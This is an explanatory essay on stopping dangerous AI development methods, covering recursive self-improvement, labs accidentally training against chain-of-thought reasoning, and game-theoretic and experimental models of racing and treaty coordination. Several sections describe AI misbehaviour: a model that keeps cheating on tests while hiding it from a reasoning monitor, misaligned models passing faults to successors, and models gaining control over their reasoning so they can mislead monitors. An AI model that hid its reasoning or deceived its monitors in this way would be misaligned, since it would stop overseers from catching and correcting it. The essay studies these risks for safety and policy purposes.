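# How AI developers and governments could agree to stop a dangerous way of building AI

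## What it means to stop a method of building AI

AI companies build their models by training on certain data, rewarding certain behaviour, and increasingly handing parts of the work to earlier models. Researchers sometimes conclude that one of these methods is too dangerous to use, but companies often do not respond with restraint. Restraint here means not using a method, or using it less, when one could. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that companies should pursue the use of AI to build better AI "very carefully, if at all". Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of those companies, and according to the essay, the practice had already begun there and across the industry.

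### How a frontier model is built

A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A frontier lab, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains the most capable models. It starts each new model with pretraining, in which a program feeds the model enormous quantities of text and has it predict each next fragment of a word. After each batch of predictions, the program adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the fragments that actually came next. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct fragment. The loss would be about 2.1 if the model always gave the correct fragment one chance in eight, and about 1.4 at one chance in four. Pretraining can also use data generated by other models, as it did for Claude Fable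 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. The lab improves it in post-training, much of which is now reinforcement learning. The lab gives the model tasks, such as repairing a faulty program. A grader, usually another program or model, scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Many models, called reasoning models, now write out a chain of thought before they answer, which people or other models can read. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the best score on the group's capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. The timing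 doesn't prove that these caused the change, but labs would be very reluctant to give up this stage of training.

The lab then uses the model in its own work, often before releasing it to customers. Models write code, run experiments and generate training data, so the model from one round helps build the next. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, described in the company's *When AI builds itself*, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller.

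Developers could stop a method at any of three points. In pretraining, they could cap the computing power or leave out text that other models wrote. In reinforcement learning, they could restrict what the grader sees and what it rewards. When using models inside the lab, they could restrict which research tasks the models take on and how far they work without supervision. Restricting public release would come too late, because by then the lab has already used the method.

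### Recursive self-improvement

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine far better than people at all intellectual activities could design better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Today "recursive self-improvement" refers to AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do more of that research.

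People use "recursive self-improvement" both for a fully autonomous process and for the first steps towards it, which causes some confusion. In June 2026 Anthropic used the phrase only for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and wrote "We are not there yet". Three months later Amodei applied it to something already starting to happen. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI reported "early signs" of it. The Japanese research organisation Sakana AI opened a lab dedicated to pursuing it.

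By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, the company said Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Humans still made most of the decisions about which problems matter and which results to trust.

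Current models occasionally act on aims that their developers did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. The danger most specific to this method is that a misaligned model could pass this fault on to the successor it builds. The fault could then grow, becoming "more frequent but less understood", in Anthropic's words, until people lose control. Faster development makes the problem worse. Human review of code is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, so the company would have to either wait for reviewers or rely on them less. Anthropic also thinks better outcomes are possible, in which progress levels off or well-aligned models solve safety problems that people could not.

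*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) calls the concept speculative and notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public while publicising its figures. The share sale is a fair reason to discount what Anthropic reports about itself, but a weaker reason to dismiss recursive self-improvement. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent 11 weeks examining the company and estimated that its models were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

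### Training on written reasoning

Some training shapes what a model writes in its chain of thought. Suppose a model that has to fix a program writes that it will fake the test result, and then does so. A monitor that reads the reasoning can catch this. But suppose that during reinforcement learning, the grader also reads the reasoning and lowers the score of any attempt that mentions cheating. The model could then raise its score either by stopping cheating or by continuing to cheat without mentioning it. If it kept cheating this way, the monitor would find no sign of it in the reasoning.

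In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues judged readable reasoning a promising but possibly fragile safety aid, and asked frontier developers to consider how their decisions affect it. A lab can damage it by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward signal in about 8 percent of training episodes. The same technical error affected two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time. A separate error had already exposed reasoning to the reward signal on a much smaller scale. Anthropic also did this with a still earlier model, Claude Opus 4, apparently because its priorities about avoiding the practice were unclear.

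Redwood, a research group that works on AI safety, thinks an audit of 100 random samples would probably have caught the larger error. If 8 percent of samples are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones all look clean is 0.92 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 4,000. The smaller error affected fewer than 0.01 percent of samples, so the same audit would have missed it at least 99 times in 100. Both figures assume that the auditor knew what to look for. Anthropic was not relying much on readable reasoning in its case for safety at the time, and Redwood does not treat the lapse as typical of the company's safety work. But the lapse does show that a lab can end up using a method it means to avoid.

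### Kinds of stop

Most of the stops that companies and governments discuss do not apply to methods of building AI. A stop on a model, for example, prevents the release of one finished system. In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release Mythos to the public, saying it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). Anthropic's researchers still used the model, and withholding it did not restrict how the company would build the next one. Amodei's policy proposals of June 2026 also apply to models. Outside testers would examine models above a threshold of computing power, and the government could block unsafe releases, according to the summary *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026).

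A stop on a capability covers any system that can do a certain thing, however its developer made it. Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons could define such a stop. The company judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. A stop on a use is narrower. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and offers Mythos to vetted customers with looser safeguards. A stop on all AI development would cover harmless methods as well as dangerous ones.

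If a method were stopped, a lab could not use it to make even a weak model, but could still train a stronger one by other methods. The rule would also cover work that customers never see, and outsiders would find a breach much harder to spot than the release of a forbidden model.

Stops differ in length and in who joins them. A pause is temporary, and one developer can take it alone. In a moratorium, a whole field or a group of states agrees to stop for a set time or until some condition is met. A ban lasts until someone repeals it. Pacing slows the growth of capabilities without stopping it, and Amodei says it "does not mean halting model training". Anthropic thinks one lab could pause immediately, but that this would have limited value because it would mainly change which lab leads. The company expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the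 same.

The value of a temporary stop depends on the work people do during it. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to exhibit the failures that matter, and compares studying their alignment then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei believes an extra year or two of alignment research with current models could greatly reduce the risk.

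### What restraint needs

Developers have to agree that a method is dangerous. OpenAI shares some of Anthropic's concern about recursive self-improvement. In December 2025 it described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers do not share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), although that is much milder than "if at all". Concern about keeping AI reasoning readable has spread beyond the labs to legal scholars. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that gains in capability cannot come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI. Open letters and surveys are the main evidence of how widely such judgements are shared.

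Agreement does little, though, if each lab thinks it is the only one that agrees. Common knowledge helps, meaning that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. A lab that fears a method but expects its rivals to keep using it has little reason to hold back, and a public warning changes that expectation only if the rivals believe the warning. Some listeners doubt such warnings, including Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, who told Stokel-Walker of Anthropic's June appeal, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down". Formal models can show how much depends on such beliefs, and experiments in which people play games for money can show how people act on them.

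Developers also need to be able to define what they are agreeing to stop. To stop training on written reasoning, a lab can require that the grader never sees the chain of thought. Even this rule may not fully work, because Redwood Research's post includes a guess that rewarding answers alone already shapes the reasoning of Claude models, which do not sharply separate the two. Recursive self-improvement is harder to define because it comes in degrees and labs are already doing some of it. A total ban would take away engineers' AI coding tools, while a partial ban would require someone to measure how far self-improvement has gone. Measurements of AI progress are relevant to this problem, as are past moratoria in which scientists had to say exactly which experiments they would forgo.

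Someone then has to check that developers have stopped. To check written reasoning, Redwood suggests altering only the reasoning in a sample of training attempts and seeing whether the score changes. This test is simple, but only people with access to the training system can run it. Checking whether a rival has stopped automating its research is harder, and Anthropic observes that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. Even when outside evaluators have access, the public may not learn much. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Trials of verification techniques would provide evidence of whether compliance can be checked.

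Developers also need a reason to comply, because any that continue while the others stop could take the lead. The reason might be an expectation that rivals will stop too, or a law with penalties. A slowdown would have to bind competing labs and several states at once, and Stokel-Walker points out that no treaty requires any of them to join. How labs have acted under their own promises, and what governments have done, shows how strong such reasons have been.

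An agreement also needs a way to change. Anthropic writes that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. If nobody has settled what lifts it, developers that agreed to a pause may end up under a ban. Regulators in other fields have written rules that are meant to be revised, and studies of those rules are the closest evidence available.

### The bar and the limit

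The bar is the level of risk at which a method counts as too dangerous to use. Whether a method reaches it depends on its safeguards and on what people know about its dangers, both of which change over time.

Better safeguards can make a suspect method acceptable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a form of training on written reasoning that is meant to make the reasoning more useful to a monitor. It rewards reasoning that has high mutual information with the model's own output, meaning that reading the reasoning greatly reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model gets no practice at fooling one. Monitorability improved in all three models tested, each of which had become less monitorable in a different way. Three models is a small sample, but a flat rule against training on reasoning would forbid training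 that repairs monitorability as well as training that damages it.

New evidence of danger can also make an accepted method unacceptable. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented this weakness as reassuring, since a model that cannot control its written reasoning will have trouble using it to mislead a monitor. Eight months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase this control. Better pretraining also improves what models can work out without written steps. These are standard ways of building a model, and until then few people had reason to consider them threats to monitoring. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect proxies, and the results fall well short of showing that ordinary reinforcement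 learning is unacceptable. But they are consistent with AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in which the UK government's AI testers report that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

In both cases, the tolerated level of risk, or the bar, stays the same, and the method goes from one side of it to the other. People loosely call this moving the bar, which does no harm as long as they don't confuse it with changing the limit. A limit is a measurable line that developers agree not to cross, meant to keep them below the bar. Companies can usefully promise to stay under a number but not to stay short of "too dangerous", though the number may turn out to be a poor measure of the risk.

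Something like this happened at Anthropic in 2026, with a warning threshold the company had set for itself. In its public risk report of August, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version put the central estimate just below 2 and conceded that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. The models were probably still below it, but the measurement was too imprecise to settle the question. Lorica reports that METR's later estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1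 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when other labs' models were included.

Developers in that position might raise the number, arguing that a doubling had proved tolerable. This would change the limit but not the bar. They might also raise it only because they were about to cross it. A release condition guards against this by stating in advance what developers must show before anyone raises or lifts the limit. For training on written reasoning, the condition might be that monitors catch planted misbehaviour at least as often after the training as before it. A condition for recursive self-improvement is much harder to write, because developers would have to show that a fault will not pass down through successors that do not yet exist.

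## What formal models say about rivals holding back

A lab that fears a method is dangerous has to decide whether to stop using it without knowing whether its rivals will stop too. Game theory is the mathematics of choices like this, in which each party's result depends on what the others choose. Its models leave out almost everything about real companies, but they show which facts and beliefs a lab's decision to stop depends on.

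### A game between two labs

Two labs each choose whether to stop using a dangerous method or race ahead with it. If both stop, each gets 6, in units that could be billions of dollars. If both race, each gets 5. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If either lab races, there is also a probability *p* of a disaster that costs each lab 100, so each loses 100*p* on average.

| One lab's choice | If the other lab stops | If the other lab races |
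|---|---|---|
| Stop | 6 | 0 − 100*p* |
| Race | 10 − 100*p* | 5 − 100*p* |

When the other lab races, the danger exists anyway, so racing is better by 5. When the other lab stops, racing is better only if 10 − 100*p* is more than 6, so *p* must be below 4 percent.

When *p* is 1 percent, a lab gets 9 by racing and 6 by stopping if the other lab stops, and 4 by racing and −1 by stopping if the other lab races. Each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 4 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to stop is worth little on its own, because either lab would gain 3 by breaking it if the other kept it.

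At 10 percent, a lab whose rival has stopped gets 6 by stopping too and 0 by racing. "All stop" is now a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither lab gains by changing its own choice alone. But "all race" is also an equilibrium, because each lab gets −5 by racing and would get −10 by stopping alone. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to go ahead if it does not.

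In an assurance game, a lab's choice depends on how far it trusts its rival. In this one, a lab does best to stop if it thinks the chance that the other lab will stop is at least 5/(1 + 100*p*). This threshold falls as the danger, *p*, rises. It is 83 percent when the danger is 5 percent, 45 percent when the danger is 10 percent, and 24 percent when the danger is 20 percent.

The labs may disagree about *p*. Suppose Lab A puts it at 1 percent and Lab B puts it at 10. A will race whatever B does. B would stop if A did, but if B knows A's estimate, it expects A to race and so races too. If B doesn't know, it may stop and lose everything to A. An agreement that rests on promises fails, even though both labs would rather stop together than race together. A expects a payoff of 6 if both stop and 4 if both race, while B expects 6 and −5. A penalty of more than 3 for racing would make the agreement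 work, since A would no longer gain by cheating.

Convincing A that the danger is really 10 percent would also help, because it would remove A's temptation to race while its rival holds back. But the labs would still need to trust each other. Two labs that both believe in a 10 percent danger will still race if each expects the other to, as they may if each wrongly thinks the other's estimate is 1 percent.

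### Racing with fewer precautions

Labs that refuse to stop can still choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams choose only their level of safety. Each team starts with a random capability between 0 and some maximum, μ, and then picks a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

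A safe success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that gives up a little safety, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and beating a rival is worth *se* to it. The expected loss is the extra risk, ε, times the chance that the team would have won anyway, which is 1/*n* with *n* teams. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*), so each team chooses that level of safety, or full safety if the figure exceeds 1. Doubling the number of teams can therefore halve the level of safety each one chooses.

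The formulas for the other cases are longer. With μ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, they give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own or their rivals' capabilities, because they can then judge when to take risks. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by dropping its precautions, and a leader that sees a rival close behind drops some of its own. More teams usually increase the danger too. But they reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks. When μ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking, is 5, going from two teams to five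 lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent.

In this model, the teams choose once and cannot respond to what they see, so information cannot help, for example by exposing a broken promise. The result therefore doesn't show that labs should hide their progress from each other.

### When one actor is enough

Better motives would not remove the problem. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers actors who all want what is best for everyone. Each can launch an initiative alone, and each estimates its value with some random error. A harmful initiative goes ahead if even one actor overestimates its value by enough.

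Let *q* be the chance that a given actor wrongly judges the initiative to be good. With *N* independent actors, the chance that at least one proceeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, which makes *q* about 16 percent. The chance that at least one actor proceeds is 29 percent with two actors, 50 percent with four and 82 percent with ten. Even if each lab had only a 5 percent chance of misjudging a method, the chance that at least one of ten labs would use it would be 40 percent.

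These figures depend heavily on the labs' errors being independent. AI researchers read the same papers and change employers often, so their errors probably overlap. If every lab always made the same mistake, the chance in the example would stay at 16 percent however many labs there were. The chance for any real group lies somewhere between 16 percent and the figure for independent errors, and nobody has measured it.

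An actor who understands the curse can correct for it by demanding more evidence before acting. In a version of the model where initiatives are as likely to be good as bad, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of four actors should proceed only if it estimates the value to be above 1, rather than above 0. The actors could also pool their evidence or let one member decide for the group. Even an arbitrary choice of member, such as the tallest, would work nearly as well as the full calculation, although Bostrom and colleagues prefer laws and other existing institutions. The equivalent for AI labs would be a rule that no lab adopts a suspect method until a common body approves it. Labs that would profit from the method have less reason to accept such a rule than the well-meaning actors in the model.

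### Agreements that hold without an enforcer

States have no world government to enforce their treaties, and labs in different countries are in much the same position. The economist Scott Barrett has long studied treaties that last without outside enforcement. A treaty is self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving, no outsider would gain by joining, and the members would not want to change its terms.

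Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, shows how a treaty can deter its members from quitting, using a game that other researchers had designed for an experiment. Six players have €40 each. Unless they pay a total of €120 into a common fund, each has a 90 percent chance of losing whatever they have kept. A treaty requires each of them to pay €20, which leaves everyone with €20. If one player quits, the treaty requires the other five to pay only €84 between them. The player who quit can pay the missing €36 and keep €4, or pay nothing and keep €4 on average. Nobody quits, because either choice leaves that player €16 worse off than staying in the treaty.

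The treaty works because every country knows exactly where the threshold for catastrophe is. Barrett found that uncertainty about how bad a catastrophe would be makes little difference, but uncertainty about the threshold usually makes this kind of coordination collapse. Without a known threshold, a country that does slightly less than its share raises the risk only slightly, and most of the added risk falls on others, so the countries are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

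This is a problem for an agreement on recursive self-improvement, because nobody knows how much automated research is too much. Developers could agree on a numerical limit, which would define cheating. But the limit would not make a small breach any more dangerous to the lab that committed it, and in Barrett's model, parties keep to the agreement because they fear disaster.

*A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett, 1998) proves that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, but how many count as small depends on the problem. Three countries are too many for some problems, while 200 are few enough for others. The small number of frontier labs is therefore an advantage, but it doesn't guarantee that they can cooperate.

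Treaty writers can also change the incentives. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, banned trade in them between members and non-members. According to *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008), members never had to impose the ban because the threat was enough. The threat was credible because cutting off non-members would also stop production from moving to them. An AI agreement could restrict access to advanced chips or customers in the same way, but only if members controlled something that outsiders needed.

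Another device is the conditional pledge, which binds a party only once enough others have joined. This removes the fear of being the only one to stop. Many treaties do this through a minimum-participation clause. The High Seas Treaty, for example, needed 60 ratifications to take effect. It reached that number in September 2025 (Carbon Pulse, *UN High Seas Treaty reaches ratification threshold to enter into force*, 2025) and took effect the following January (Glover, *Too Many Cooks Spoil the Treaty*, 2026). Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009) explain why countries that would like to free-ride still agree to such clauses. In their model, countries set the minimum themselves, and some but not all of them form a coalition.

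A partial coalition is much more useful for protecting the sea than for stopping a method that one lab could use to cause a global disaster. In the two-lab game, the full danger returns if even one lab races. Requiring everyone to join would address this, but it would also let any party block the agreement, a problem that Bostrom and colleagues identify as the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If 20 states each have an independent 95 percent chance of ratifying, a treaty that needs all of them has a 36 percent chance of taking effect. A treaty that needs only 18 has a 92 percent chance, but it may leave two states free to carry on.

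Conditional offers have a poor record in climate policy. In 1992 the European Community proposed a carbon and energy tax on the condition that other industrialised countries adopted it too. They declined, and the Community dropped the tax. Before the Kyoto climate talks, Europe offered to cut emissions by 15 percent on similar terms, but eventually agreed to 8 percent. Barrett adds that the Kyoto Protocol's own participation condition did little to change countries' behaviour.

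The two-lab game suggests why. Above the 4 percent threshold, a conditional pledge is nearly all a lab needs, because the lab wants to stop as long as the other does. Below the threshold, each lab would sign and then cheat. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* reaches a similar conclusion about countries' pledges to make extra emissions cuts in proportion to the cuts others make. These pledges can sustain cooperation if they are binding, but they are "cheap talk" if countries can go back on them.

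### Models of the present race

Newer models describe how a race unfolds over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change their speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction, *g*, of the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability stays within what safety research can handle. Once it exceeds that level, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's.

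If the danger beyond the line is constant, the result depends on how the rate of disaster compares with the growth a firm gives up by slowing down. When both firms slow down to the speed of safety research, each gives up growth of (1 − *g*)(α − β), because the rival's slowdown makes up for part of the loss. A firm that slows alone gives up (1 − *g*)α. With *g* at one half, α at 2 and β at 1, the losses are 0.5 and 1. If the rate of disaster is below 0.5, the firms race. If it is above 1, a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does, so constant racing is no longer stable. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both stable, as in the assurance game.

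A small difference in payoff can be enough to keep a leader racing. In one example from the middle range, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. Faster safety research helps by reducing what a developer loses by keeping to the safe pace, but Fudenberg and Koh find that it never fully removes the racing outcome when the danger rises steadily with distance from the line.

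Secrecy makes pacing harder. A firm that can hide its progress for a time *L* can gain a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival reacts. With *g* at one half, six months of secrecy gives a lead equal to three months of progress at top speed. In the middle range, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing access to a lab, could shorten that delay. Information about rivals helps in this model because the firms can respond to what they learn, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite in a model where firms cannot.

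In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe an earlier model in which firms cannot restart once they stop. If the firms can observe each other only very poorly, each learns that its rival has stopped too late to match it, and racing until disaster becomes one of the stable outcomes. Each firm may also suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. With moderate trust, the firms may stop at once or race to ruin, while with high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

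*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) numerically models a race among three labs. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to capabilities research. In the model, more capable systems are more dangerous, but safety knowledge builds up each month and reduces the danger. If a lab reaches AI that surpasses human experts a year before a rival does, its odds of winning a commercial prize over that rival are multiplied by 2.5.

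Gan then calculates how much one more month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard, the monthly rate of disaster added up over the whole period, before a lab will accept it. Under a rule that bound all three labs, a reduction of 0.0025 would make up for receiving the profits a month later. A lab that sets its own pace needs a reduction of about 0.083. Of that, 0.0025 again makes up for the delayed profits, 0.005 arises because the lab counts only a third of the hazard it adds, and 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize.

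The racing labs finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6 percent. If the rule could delay them by no more than a year, the chance would be 47 percent. With two racing labs, the chance would be 53 percent, and with four it would be 81 percent.

None of this is evidence that the real race is this dangerous, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the pull of the prize so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. The paper's emphasis on the prize also depends on the order in which changes are made to the model. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but the contest accounts for only 39 percent of the gap if each lab is first made to count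 all the hazard it adds.

The case for restraint in these models depends most on the assumption that safety knowledge grows with time. If it doesn't, slowing down only prolongs exposure to danger, and in Gan's calculations even a common rule would not slow the labs.

An agreement to pause can also weaken over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries in a pause during which computing power keeps growing. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumes work can catch up with the frozen frontier, and the less time the other has to respond. In one worked example, cooperation is sustainable only until month 18.9.

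*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is more optimistic about states. It argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game, and that people who think an agreement would need near-perfect verification wrongly assume a prisoner's dilemma. On this view, two states could establish trust by showing each other that they are reliably rational. But rationality is enough only if the parties also roughly agree on how dangerous racing is. Lab A in the two-lab game is perfectly rational, and it still races because it thinks the danger is 1 percent.

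### What the models take for granted

The 4 percent threshold is the extra profit from racing alone, 10 − 6, divided by the loss in a disaster, 100. If racing alone were worth 30, the threshold would be 24 percent. If instead each lab lost 1,000 in a disaster, it would be 0.4 percent. Nobody knows the real figures, and a company's own losses are much smaller than the world's. Fudenberg and Koh count only the end of the firms' profits as the loss from a disaster, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

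The result also depends on the payoff from joint racing. If two racing labs got 8 each instead of 5, a lab that put the danger at 1 percent would expect 7 from racing and 6 from stopping, so it would refuse even a perfectly enforced agreement.

The two-lab game also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. Suppose instead that each racing lab runs its own separate risk of *p*. If *p* were above about 5.3 percent, each lab would do best to stop racing regardless of what the other did, and trust would no longer matter. The game's assumption is closer to the truth if the danger comes from whichever system is most advanced, since a second racer may then add little. But if any lab could lose control of its own system, every additional racer adds risk.

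Most of these models have two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two identical rivals but notes that the real one may include private companies and smaller states. Trust is harder with more players. At a danger of 10 percent, a lab with one rival needs to be 45 percent sure that the rival will stop. With eight rivals, each independently 90 percent likely to stop, there would be a 43 percent chance that all of them stop, so the lab would race, assuming the payoffs carried over from the two-player case.

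People within a lab may also disagree about the danger. Its chief executive may put the risk at 10 percent while the investors who could replace that executive put it at 1 percent. The company may then behave like Lab A, whatever its leader says in public. The same applies to a government whose security officials and economic ministers disagree. Internal disagreement can also make a lab more cautious than its owners would like, as when staff refuse to work on a method.

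The most serious omission from these models is disagreement about whether the danger is real. The race models assume that every player has the same estimate of the risk. The unilateralist's curse centres on disagreement but leaves out rivalry. The "crazy type" in *Racing to Ruin* comes closest to combining the two, since it never stops, and a sane lab that thought the danger was tiny would behave the same way.

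A lab that doubts the danger would race, and so would a lab that takes the danger seriously but expects its rivals to cheat. Outsiders cannot tell the two apart by their actions alone. Better evidence of the danger might persuade the lab that doubts it, but the lab that already believes in it needs some assurance that the others will stop.

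## What happens when people play such games for money

Milinski and colleagues designed the six-player game that Barrett used to show how a treaty can deter its members from quitting. In *The collective-risk social dilemma* (2008), they had students play it without a treaty. Each player started with €40 and anonymously paid €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group paid less than €120 in total, the players risked losing the money they had left, and the researchers varied that risk.

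Thirty groups played, ten at each of three levels of risk. When the chance of loss was 90 percent, five groups reached the target and the other five narrowly missed it. One group succeeded at 50 percent, and none did at 10 percent.

A player who pays €2 in every round keeps €20 if the group succeeds. In a group where nobody pays, each player keeps €4 on average when the risk is 90 percent, €20 when it is 50 percent and €36 when it is 10 percent. So the groups at 10 percent had good reason not to pay, and those at 50 percent had nothing to gain on average by paying. The five failures at 90 percent are more worrying, because the players knew the target and the risk and would each have been far better off in a group that succeeded, but had no way to agree on who would pay what.

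### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Those students knew exactly how much they had to contribute to avoid the loss. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested what happens when players don't know this. Their 500 students played in groups of ten. Each had €11 to spend on poker chips for the group, up to ten at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip returned €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell below a threshold, every player lost €15. Each player also had €20 that they couldn't spend on chips, so that nobody would lose their own money.

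After five practice rounds with changing partners, each group played once for real. Each player proposed a total for the group and made a non-binding pledge of chips, and the whole group saw these figures before anyone paid. In one version, the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips. In the other four, they knew only a range centred on 150, with every number in it equally likely, and a computerised spinning wheel picked the threshold after they had paid.

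When the threshold is exactly 150, each of the ten players can give 15 chips, five of them expensive. If nine do so and the tenth withholds one expensive chip, the tenth saves €1 but loses €15 because the group falls short. Nobody gains by withholding, so the agreement holds without an enforcer.

If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the group has to give 200 chips to be completely safe. Each chip short of 200 adds one percentage point to the risk of disaster, which costs every player €0.15 on average, and each player also misses the €0.05 the chip would have returned. A player who withholds an expensive chip saves €1 but loses €0.20. The ten players together lose €2, so the group does best when everyone gives everything, but each player does better by keeping the expensive chips. If the other nine give all their chips, a player can gain €8 on average by withholding the ten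 expensive ones.

If all ten reason this way, the total falls to 100 and disaster is certain. Even the cheap chips then lose money, because a player pays €0.10 for each one and gets back €0.05. The threshold still exists, and crossing it is as bad as before, but the players are now in a prisoner's dilemma.

The same arithmetic works for any range. If *X* is the loss, *R* is the width of the range, *b* is what a chip returns to each player and *c* is its price, then withholding a chip costs its owner *X*/*R* + *b* and saves *c*. Cooperation can sustain itself only if *R* is no more than *X*/(*c* − *b*). With a loss of €15, a return of €0.05 and a price of €1, the dividing line is at 15.8 chips. The results fell on either side of it as predicted:

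| Threshold | What an expensive chip is worth to its buyer | Chips needed for safety | Average chips given | Players who gave what they pledged | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05, if it decides the outcome | 150 | 151 | 98% | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 155 | 154 | 80% | 4 of 10 for certain; the rest had a 30–80% chance |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 160 | 117 | 55% | None |
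| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 165 | 113 | 46% | None |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 200 | 77 | 18% | One had a 7% chance; the rest had none |

Each version had only ten groups, but the difference between the second and third rows is too large to attribute to chance. In both middle versions, every group gave less than the lowest possible threshold.

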